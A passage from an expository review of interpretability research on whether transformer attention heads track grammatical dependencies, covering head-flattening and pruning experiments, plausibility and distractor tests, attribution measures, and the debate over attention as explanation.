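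Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, found further support for it in BERT-base. They replaced words in a sentence with others of the same class, such as "kids" with "girls", and averaged the attention weights over the resulting sentences. This should weaken links that depend on a particular word's meaning and leave the grammatical ones. Trees built from these averages contained 59.0% of the links in the surface-syntactic annotation, but only 46.4% of those in UD. They contained 2.3% of UD's links between verbs and oblique nouns. Distance is again a possible reason, because the trees contained 76% of UD's links between neighbouring words and only 25% of the others. *The Grammar Does the Work* cites a study by Osborne and Gerdes in which converting UD trees to a purely syntactic scheme shortened the average link in nearly all languages.

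### Flattening the selected attention heads

To test whether the models use these attention heads, Sashida and colleagues disabled them in the three decoder-only models. They ranked all attention heads by their accuracy on verbs and nouns and took the top tenth, then did the same for verbs and prepositions. In GPT-2 XL, each set has 120 of the 1,200 attention heads.

As Kovaleva and colleagues had done with BERT, the researchers gave each selected attention head an even spread of weights, but they left the weight on the first token unchanged. If token *i* gives the first token a weight of *a*, each of the *i* tokens after it, up to and including token *i* itself (counting the first token as 0), receives

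$$\frac{1-a}{i}$$

Suppose a start marker precedes "He sat on", and the head's attention weights from "on" are 0.40 to the marker, 0.05 to "He", 0.50 to "sat" and 0.05 to "on" itself. After flattening, the marker keeps its 0.40 and the three words get 0.20 each, so "sat" no longer gets more weight than the other two words. The first token's weight is kept because it can be an attention sink, and moving its large weight to ordinary words could itself do damage.

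The researchers measured the effect on two tests. *BLiMP* (2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. The passages average about 75 tokens, and people could guess the word after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

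For GPT-2 XL, the paper by Sashida and colleagues reports these losses:

| Flattened attention heads | Loss on BLiMP (points) | Loss on LAMBADA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for verb and noun | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top tenth for verb and preposition | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these losses are larger than those from flattening the same number of randomly chosen attention heads. Flattening both sets together causes a slightly larger loss than the two separate losses combined, even though some heads belong to both sets. Heads in one set may partly make up for flattened heads in the other, or the damage may grow faster as more heads are flattened.

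The researchers repeated the experiment with 5%, 15% and 25% of the attention heads, with the other two models, and with the other eight relations. Selecting by the path usually did more damage than selecting by the single relation, and both usually did more than random selection, though in Llama 3 the difference from random selection was smaller on LAMBADA. For parataxis, UD's label for loosely attached clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", flattening the selected attention heads did about as much damage as flattening random ones. Sashida and colleagues suggest that the label covers too many different constructions to produce a consistent attention pattern. No decoder-only model has an attention head that gets more than about a quarter of these links right, so the selected heads may hardly differ from random ones.

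The random control flattens the same number of attention heads, but it doesn't match how much flattening changes them. If an attention head puts 95% of its weight on the first token, flattening can redistribute only the other 5%. Many attention heads in these models put most of their weight on the first token, but an attention head can score well on a relation only if its largest weight is often on another token. Flattening therefore probably changes the selected attention heads more than the random ones, whether or not the selected ones have anything to do with grammar. A better control would use random attention heads that put about as much weight on the first token as the selected ones do.

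### Why the loss on LAMBADA is so large

Without the path-selected attention heads, GPT-2 XL loses 25 points on LAMBADA, a test of long context, and about a fifth as many on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The two losses aren't on the same scale, since guessing gets half of BLiMP's pairs right and almost none of LAMBADA's words. Still, the loss on LAMBADA suggests that these heads do something more general than track grammar.

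One possibility is copying. More than 80% of LAMBADA's passages already contain the missing word, and nearly half of the missing words are names. One passage includes "said Gabriel", "said Heather" and "said Flannery", then ends with "said", and the missing word is "Gabriel". Induction, which copies what followed a word earlier in the text, would narrow the choice to those three names.

Induction depends on attention to the previous token, and the researchers' selection method probably led them to flatten some attention heads that provide it. A head that always attended to the previous word would get 47.7% of verb–preposition pairs right, which may well put it in the top tenth. It would get only 2% of verb–noun pairs right, so selecting heads by that relation would rarely include it. This could explain much of the difference between 25.17 and 4.70 points without reference to grammar.

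Nobody has tested this explanation. Ranking attention heads by their accuracy on non-adjacent pairs would keep most previous-token heads out of the selected set. Separately scoring the LAMBADA passages that don't contain the missing word would show whether the loss comes mainly from copying.

The BLiMP results are also fairly unspecific. The tests cover things like agreement, reflexive pronouns and question formation, and none is devoted to the link between verbs and prepositions. Selecting heads by the path tended to lower scores slightly more across many of the 67 tests, although the difference varied and was sometimes very small. Attention heads that link "on" to "sat" may contribute to all these constructions, but losing access to the previous word could also lower scores on many of them.

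## Do these attention heads respond to grammar alone?

In ordinary text, the word that fits a relation grammatically usually also fits it by meaning. The object of "ate" is nearly always something edible, so an attention head that linked food words to "ate" would find many objects without using grammar. Relation accuracy is measured on such text, so it can't show whether a head uses grammar or meaning.

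Researchers can separate grammar from other cues by writing test sentences that keep the grammatical structure fixed and change the meaning, or by adding a distractor, a wrong word that the attention head might attend to for some other reason. A head that responds only to grammar should give the grammatical partner the same weight in every version.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

McGee and colleagues call a process "encapsulated" if other kinds of information can't influence it. Human sentence processing is not encapsulated. In "We met the owner of the company that was sold yesterday", for example, readers assume the company was sold, not the owner, because they know that people are rarely sold. The researchers reasoned that if any part of a language model processes grammar in an encapsulated way, it is most likely to be the specialised attention heads.

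In the 2024 version of their study, they chose the best attention head for four relations in BERT-base and three in the smallest GPT-2. (For GPT-2 they counted only links that its masking allows. Its best attention head for objects reached 81.6%, against a baseline of 40.6%, so a small decoder-only model can have an object attention head nearly as accurate as BERT's.) They then wrote 50 sentence pairs for each relation. One pair starts from the plausible sentence "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and swaps its last two nouns to make an implausible one, "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor".

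The last noun is the direct object in both sentences. The object attention heads attend from the object to the verb, so the researchers compared the weight from "sculpture" to "showed" in the first sentence with the weight from "visitor" to "showed" in the second. The second sentence also contains a lure, "sculpture", which is something a guide would plausibly show but is not the direct object there. For subjects, they used pairs such as "The surfer at the beach rescued a swimmer" and "The beach at the surfer rescued a swimmer". For objects of prepositions, they replaced one noun instead of swapping two.

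The table shows how the weights in the implausible sentences differed from those in the plausible ones:

| Model | Relation | Attention head | Correct link | Link with the lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Direct object | 7-9 | weaker | no clear change |
| BERT | Subject | 7-1 | weaker | stronger |
| BERT | Object of preposition | 7-10 | weaker | stronger |
| BERT | Indirect object | 6-9 | no clear change | no clear change |
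| GPT-2 | Direct object | 2-8 | weaker | stronger |
| GPT-2 | Subject | 4-3 | weaker | stronger |
| GPT-2 | Object of preposition | 2-0 | weaker | no clear change |

The correct link weakened in six of the seven cases. BERT did not need meaning to parse these sentences, since it sees all the words and the grammar is unambiguous. Meaning may have been somewhat useful to GPT-2 in the subject sentences, because at "rescued" the text could still continue "by the lifeguard was grateful", which would make the surfer the one rescued.

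For direct objects, the lure's link to the verb was stronger than the true object's link in both models. Position may explain part of this. In "showed the sculpture a visitor", the lure ("sculpture") is two words after the verb, the most common distance for a direct object, and the true object ("visitor") is four words after it. In BERT, the nearer noun gave the verb about the same weight whether it was "visitor" or "sculpture". But position can't explain why the true object's link weakened, because the true object is in the same place in both sentences.

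An attention head can also link a word to the correct word more weakly and still give that correct word the most attention. "Sculpture" and "visitor" have separate rows in the table of attention weights, so both can attend most to "showed". The most-attended-word test would then count "visitor" as correct even if its link to "showed" is weaker.

McGee and colleagues point out that their implausible sentences are also less predictable. In a model's training data, "sculpture" has probably appeared as the object of "showed" more often than "visitor" has, and this alone could change the attention weights. They suggest adding sentences that are plausible but rare, such as "The guide showed the visitor a cyanotype". If plausibility matters in itself, the link from "cyanotype" should be stronger than its rarity would predict.

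Another possible explanation is that an attention head favours "sculpture" as an object whatever the verb is, because English objects are often things. The published examples for subjects and direct objects don't rule this out, because they swap a person with a thing or a place. Pairs like "drank the tea" and "drank the bread" would show whether the head responds to the combination of verb and noun.

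Meaning can influence how a language model processes grammar without being essential to it. McGee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models chose the right verb form in nonsense such as "the colorless green ideas that I ate with the chair sleep". They also cite two studies in which the grammatical information in models' vectors got worse for nonsense sentences and for sentences with made-up words.

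### Distractors in agreement and reflexives

A distractor can also share a grammatical feature with the right word, such as being singular. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, measured how BERT-base divides its attention between a verb's subject and another noun. For each layer, they averaged the weights over all twelve attention heads and calculated a confusion score:

$$\text{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{distractor}}}$$

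Here *a* is the average weight from the verb to each noun. The score is 0 if the subject gets all of this weight and 1 if the two nouns share it equally. The researchers generated 10,000 sentences of each type and averaged the scores over all the layers:

| Sentence | Does the distractor match the verb? | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | yes | 0.97 |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | no | 0.93 |
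| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | yes | 0.85 |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | no | 0.81 |

All four scores are close to 1. Even the lowest, 0.81, means that only about 57% of the weight is on the subject. A distractor with the same number as the verb causes slightly more confusion, but the type of phrase it belongs to makes a bigger difference. Distance can't explain the effect of phrase type, because the distractor comes right before "does" in all four sentences, and the subject is further away in the two with a relative clause ("that can comfort..."), where confusion is lower. BERT's attention is therefore sensitive to sentence structure here, though only weakly.

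For reflexive pronouns, gender mattered more than structure. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", grammar rules out "prince" as the antecedent, so its gender should be irrelevant. Yet the score was 0.99 with "prince" and 0.89 with "princess". Lin and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of distractor adds to the score:

| Distractor | Same gender as the pronoun | Different gender |
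|---|---|---|
| In a position where grammar allows an antecedent | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Inside a relative clause, where it does not | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Changing the gender shifts the score by 0.08 to 0.10, while moving the noun to a position that grammar rules out shifts it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, extended the agreement test to other languages, using BERT-type models for English, German, Russian and Turkish. They measured the entropy of the verb's attention, or how widely it is spread, in the layer where verbs most reliably attend to their subjects. In ungrammatical English sentences where a singular subject such as "the statue in the elves' gardens" has a plural verb, changing "garden" to "gardens" raised the entropy by 0.095, while changing "elf's" to "elves'" raised it by only 0.002. This makes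 grammatical sense, because "gardens" has the form of a possible subject and the possessive "elves'" does not.

The English effect is modest, at a little over twice its standard error. In the other three languages, no average change was larger than its standard error, so the English result may not hold more widely.

Both studies averaged over every attention head in a layer. In a model of this size, each head contributes only a twelfth of that average, so a specialised head could ignore distractors completely even if they affected the average. The averages therefore can't show whether the specialised heads are the ones responding to the distractors.

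Similar confusion appears outside attention weights. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a probe trained on models' vectors tends to link a verb to the noun beside it when that noun has the same grammatical number as the subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) finds that language models choose the right verb form less often when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

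### One subject attention head in three studies

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, looked at specialised attention heads directly. They studied agreement errors such as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Readers notice this error less than they would if the nearby noun were "cabinet", because the plural noun seems to fit the verb. They showed that the probabilities GPT-2 gives to words predict this effect, both for verbs and for reflexive pronouns.

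Similarly, attention head 4-3 in the smallest GPT-2 usually attends from a verb to its subject, but it spreads its attention more widely when a distractor matches the verb in number.

This is weaker evidence against a purely grammatical attention head than the plausibility results are. Number is a grammatical feature, so an attention head that used only grammatical cues could still divide its weight in "The key to the cabinets are rusty" between "key", which is in the subject's position, and "cabinets", which is plural like the verb.

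McGee and colleagues independently chose head 4-3 as GPT-2's subject attention head and found that plausibility affected it. The same head appears in a third study, *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023), which used sentences like "Sue remembered the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". The subject of "shattered" is "butler" and its object is "plate", while "cup" has no direct grammatical link to the verb. Ryu replaced "plate" with "letter" and "cup" with "tie", which don't shatter, and counted how often attention from the verb was stronger to the breakable noun than to its replacement.

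Attention head 4-3 is one of nineteen, out of GPT-2's 144, that favoured the plausible noun more than 70% of the time in both positions (the paper gives the total as eighteen but lists nineteen). Neither "plate" nor "cup" is the subject, so even the weight that 4-3 gives to other nouns partly depends on how well they suit the verb. But the test compares "cup" with "tie", not with the subject, "butler", so it doesn't show that 4-3 prefers a plausible noun to the real subject.

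GPT-2's object attention head, 2-8, is not on the list. This does not contradict McGee and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured attention in opposite directions. Attention head 2-8 specialises in attending from an object back to its verb, while in Ryu's sentences the verb comes last and attends back to the nouns.

Ryu then disabled all the plausibility-sensitive attention heads together. In the intact model, "shattered" was about 4.8 bits more surprising with an implausible object than with a plausible one. (A word's surprisal in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability.) Disabling these heads reduced the difference to 0.8 bits, while disabling the same number of random heads reduced it to 2.4 bits on average. Some of the reduction is probably due to general damage to the model, since disabling just one of the selected heads, 0-10, raised the average surprisal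 of all the words in a short story from 5.47 to 7.27 bits.

Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a recurrent language model with only one attention head, so they did not have to select specialised heads. The model learned to link verbs to their subjects without grammatical annotation, and both grammatical and semantic distractors affected it much as they affect human readers. With only one head, the model could not handle grammar and meaning in separate heads. The heads in BERT and GPT-2 could have specialised more strictly, so it is more surprising that they mix grammar and meaning.

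### Attention heads that follow meaning across constructions

The opposite experiment keeps the meaning fixed and changes the grammar. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, wrote sentences about giving in twelve constructions, including these:

- The man gave the woman the milk.
- It was the woman who was given the milk by the man.

In "The man gave the woman milk" and "The woman was given milk by the man", the man is the giver, but he is the subject only in the first sentence. Either person could plausibly give the other milk, so a model has to use the grammar to work out who gave it.

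For each attention head in BERT, the researchers trained a classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, using the head's weights between the content words. They tested it on constructions it hadn't seen in training, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifier for head 5 in layer 11 was right 79% of the time. In most constructions, the verb in this head gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient, whether the giver was the subject or came after "by".

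These are two different relations in a treebank, so a search for attention heads that track subjects would underrate this one. The head still depends on grammar, since grammar is the only clue to who gave the milk, but it groups words by their role in the event rather than by their grammatical relation to the verb.

Other attention heads find words that show which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied them in Pythia models, using phrases such as "friendly lamb", where "friendly" suggests the animal, not the meat. In the 14-million-parameter model, different attention heads attended to the helpful word depending on its part of speech. In the 410-million-parameter model, some attended to it whether it was a verb, a noun or an adjective, though they attended more to certain types. In "He swung the bat", the helpful word, "swung", is also the governor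 of "bat", so the most-attended-word test could count such an attention head as finding an object's verb when it was responding to a clue to the word's meaning.

### What an "object attention head" may track

An attention head can use grammar and meaning together because its score is a single number. The query and the key can each contain several kinds of information, and the products all go into the same sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being the object of "showed" adds 3 to a noun's score for that verb and being something people often show adds 1. If the other six words in the sentence each score 0, the weight on "showed" is

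$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+6} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{for "sculpture"} \qquad \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+6} \approx 0.77 \quad\text{for "visitor"}$$

The weight falls, as it did in McGee and colleagues' experiment, but "showed" still gets by far the most attention. It would be fair to call an attention head like this an object attention head, because meaning only slightly changes its attention. If the numbers were reversed, with 1 for grammar and 3 for meaning, the head would mostly track likely verb-object pairs. It might still find many objects in newspaper text, because most objects there are likely ones for their verbs.

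Clark and colleagues measured 86.8% accuracy for BERT's best attention head for finding objects, but we can't tell from that figure whether the head mainly follows grammar or relies on familiar word pairs. Scoring the same head on sentences with unlikely objects would help. If accuracy stayed near 87%, the head would mainly be following grammar. The larger the drop, the more its success on ordinary text would depend on familiar word pairs.

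## Does an attention weight show what an attention head contributes?

Most of the evidence so far consists of attention weights. A weight doesn't show how large a token's value vector is or which words' information that vector carries. Even when the vector is large, the model might make the same prediction with different weights.

### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that includes the vectors. An attention head's output is a sum with one term per token:

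$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \qquad\qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here *x* is a token's vector as it enters the layer. *Wⱽ* and *bⱽ* turn it into a value vector, and *Wᴼ* is the attention head's part of the matrix that produces the layer's output. Token *j*'s contribution is the length (norm) of its term, ‖α*ᵢⱼ* *f*(*xⱼ*)‖, which is the attention weight times the length of *f*(*xⱼ*).

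Suppose that "cat" attends to just two tokens and that vectors have only two numbers (all values are invented):

| Token | Attention weight | *f*(*x*) | Length of *f*(*x*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| chased | 0.2 | (3.6, −4.8) | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The separator has four times the weight of "chased", but "chased" contributes three times as much.

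Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. In one attention head in layer 2, the lengths of *f*(*x*) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The start marker, separators, periods and commas received large weights, as in the earlier study, but generally contributed little. For separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), which supports the no-op hypothesis.

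For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so large weights on them are not systematically cancelled out. The most-attended-word test ignores separators, so this problem affects relation accuracies less than it affects claims about where most attention goes. However, common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, so a link to "the" may carry less information than an equally strong link to a noun. This matters most in decoder-only models, where the noun has to attend to "the".

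The choice of measure can also change which word an attention head seems to select. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words between the two languages more accurately with contributions than with weights. But measuring a contribution by the length of its vector ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

Researchers have also used measures of this kind to study grammar. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) used agreement examples such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where the form of "do" depends on "pictures". *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) compared several measures, including attention weights and vector lengths, on words that provide grammatical cues.

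### Positions that carry several words

In deeper layers, attending to the position of "chased" is not the same as attending to the word "chased" alone. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each position in BERT-base. They measured how strongly the vector *e* at position *j* responds to a small change in input token *i*, then divided by the total for all tokens:

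$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token (%) | Positions where another token has a larger share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 10.7 | 30 |

The attention head that best links objects to their verbs in BERT is in layer 8. When "cat" attends to "chased" in this head, it may also pick up information about the subject that earlier layers have stored at the position of "chased".

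The word is still a reasonable label for the position. Its 14.4% share is more than eight times the 1.7% it would have if every token contributed equally, given that the texts averaged 58 tokens. Brunner and colleagues could also use a simple trained transformation to identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. Most of the information added from other words came from nearby ones.

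Sometimes, though, the word an attention head attends to is a misleading guide to the information it uses. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that gives a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier attention head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The attention head seems to respond partly to a mismatch between countries.

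### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. For example, if three tokens have value vectors that are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also give 2, although only this second set gives the middle token the most weight. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so this is generally possible in texts of more than 65 tokens.

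Subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output corrects for this and, in the middle layers, removes the peak in attention to separators. The proof has little bearing on relation accuracy, because most treebank sentences are shorter than 65 tokens. It also shows only that other weights would give the same output, not that BERT's queries and keys would ever produce them.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

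A better-known debate is about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. It began with non-transformer text classifiers. Most used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, followed by an attention layer that combines the resulting vectors.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true. Average rank correlations between the weights and gradient-based measures of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. The correlations were higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, for a simpler network that processed each word separately, which suggests that weights and gradients disagree partly because information mixes between positions.

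In one negative film review, the attention weights emphasised "waste". The researchers found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was a classifier for diabetes in medical records. When it had detected the disease, usually from a few telling words, changing the weights did change the prediction.

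Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the item with the largest attention weight and rescaled the others. On each of their four datasets, the classifier's decision stayed the same for more than 84% of texts. Removing the top item still changed the decision more often than removing a random one, so the weights were somewhat informative. But when they removed items one by one until the decision changed, going in order of gradient usually took fewer removals than going in order of weight.

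In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights made little difference.

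They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. This worked on several tasks, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights were informative in themselves, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple classifier that processed each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
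|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the imitating model's weights were much worse on three. The original weights are therefore not arbitrary, even though other weights can lead to the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to how the model reached its prediction or only plausible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that finding which input words drove a prediction calls for methods designed to do so, such as gradients.

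### Replacing attention with fixed averages

In a related test on transformers, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*) replaced each attention head's table of weights with its average over many texts, using the same table for every input. About 90% of these fixed tables still gave more weight to the token itself or its neighbours, so much of the attention to nearby positions remained. But a fixed table can't link an object to its verb when the distance between them varies.

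For each task, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's vectors and left the model itself unchanged. These are the scores for RoBERTa-base, where the last column shows what happens when all attention weights are zero:

| Task | Ordinary attention | Fixed averages | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
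| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Identifying parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Across six models, replacing the attention weights with fixed averages lowered scores by a mean of only 8%. Replacing the weights in only the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on the input made little difference. Hassid and colleagues conclude that these models rely on attention less than people had thought, although scores fell more for the better models.

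Scores fell by a third on judging acceptability, the task closest to grammar, which is a much larger loss than the average. Scores on parts of speech, which often depend on the word itself, were unaffected. The models' ability to predict hidden words also declined more than their performance on most of these tasks. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are so specialised in predicting hidden words that they adapt poorly to changes. But training on that task shaped their attention heads, so it is arguably the better test of what those heads do. The newly trained classifiers may also have made up for some of the damage in the other tasks.

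### What Clark and colleagues' answer protects

Clark and colleagues responded to Jain and Wallace in their own paper, saying they wanted to know what information BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction. They consider it an important finding if an attention head has learned a grammatical relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head in a later task.

The claim that attention head 8-10 attends from most objects to their verbs describes the weights BERT computes, so it remains true even if other weights would give the same prediction. To produce this pattern, the queries and keys must contain information that helps pick out the verb. The pattern comes from training, since no attention head in an untrained BERT-large came close to it. It therefore probably helped BERT predict words at some point, or developed alongside something that did.

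High relation accuracy doesn't show that attention head 8-10 passes information about "chased" to "cat", because that depends on the value vector and on what else the verb's position contains. It also doesn't show that BERT uses the link between them to predict words. Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to syntax may be one reason for BERT's success, but testing this requires changing the model and measuring the effect.

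### Tracing where an attention head attends and what it writes

Newer methods try to explain both the weight and its effect. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each token's vector into features, directions that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The attention score between two tokens is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum with a term for each pair of features, one from each token. The largest terms show which pairs make the score high.

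To trace what the attention head then writes, they calculate how much it contributes to the link between a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in the next layer:

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h$$

Here *a* is a feature's strength, *v* is its direction, *Vₕ* and *Oₕ* are the matrices attention head *h* uses to pass information, and α*ₕ* is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Unlike the norm measure, this measure takes direction into account.

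Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attention heads involved respond partly to the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature from those heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. The method doesn't fully explain attention weights, because it explains a token's score, and the token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

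*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which describes attention heads with readable rules, notes that the features that matter for where a head attends are not necessarily those that matter for what it outputs.

The main examples for these tracing methods are not dependency relations, although some circuit research covers syntax, such as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). Kamath and colleagues trace repeated names, antonyms and multiple-choice answers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic categories and how models track which items belong together. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) explains an attention link through features for large quantities and opposites.

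*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks down a model's parameters instead of its vectors, comes closest to grammar. It traces attention to the previous "syntax boundary", such as a bracket, punctuation mark or line break. Almost every attention head in the layer seems to take part, so a search for the best attention head would miss most of this behaviour. But attention to a boundary is not a link between a governor and its dependent.

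Luger and colleagues report that an attention head that researchers had studied for its role in tracking line length also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 to each other, and does the same for the pieces of long words. A treebank test can likewise identify one thing an attention head does and miss the rest.

Feature tracing could show how much of an object attention head's score between "sculpture" and "showed" comes from grammatical features and how much comes from the fact that people often show sculptures. It could then show whether the attention head writes information about the verb, the noun's role or something else.

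## Do models rely on these attention heads?

Researchers can test whether a model relies on an attention head by disabling the head, forcing its attention weights to other values, or replacing its output with its output for a different sentence. The first large experiments measured how many heads a model could lose. More recent ones trace how the network processes particular grammatical constructions.

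### Functions of attention heads in a translation encoder

In a 2019 study, Voita and colleagues tested whether attention heads follow grammatical relations, then removed heads from the same models. The models were transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. The study concentrated on the encoder, which processes the English sentence with 48 attention heads across six layers.

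They first used layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each attention head contributes to the translation. This method starts from the score of the word the model chooses next and passes it back through the network. At each step, it divides the score among the components that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. In every layer, a few heads received much larger shares than the others.

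Many of these heads had a recognisable function. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if it put its largest attention weight on the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it beat the positional baseline for some dependency relation by at least 10%. The table shows the best accuracies in two English-to-Russian models, one trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, and the other on film subtitles. "Verb to object" means that the verb attends most to its object.

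| Link | WMT (%) | WMT baseline (%) | Subtitles (%) | Subtitles baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Verb to subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adverb to verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |

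As in BERT, the margins are large for objects and small for adjectives. The model trained on subtitles is much better at subjects than the one trained on WMT. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because 53% of the subjects in subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT, so the model has to choose among more Russian verb forms. Sentence length could also explain part of the difference, because subtitles average 8 tokens per sentence and WMT 24, so subtitles have fewer wrong words to attend to. The researchers did not test either explanation.

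A third function, unrelated to grammatical relations, is pointing to the rarest words in a sentence. One attention head in the first layer did this in every model. In the subtitle model, it picked the single rarest token 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up only of very common words. Relevance propagation ranked this head far above the others in its layer.

### Switching attention heads off with gates

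Voita and colleagues then multiplied the output of each attention head by a number *g*, called a gate. A gate of 1 leaves the attention head as it is and a gate of 0 removes it. They continued training the finished model with a penalty for open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary translation error, and the sum is the expected number of open gates among the *h* attention heads. A larger λ increases the penalty for each open gate, so more of them close. The gates are random during training because the number of open gates changes in whole steps, which provides no gradient to follow, while the probability that a gate is zero changes smoothly. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed.

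On WMT, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 attention heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points. When pruning had left 17 heads in the subtitle model, they still covered all the functions the researchers had identified. The positional and syntactic heads were pruned last.

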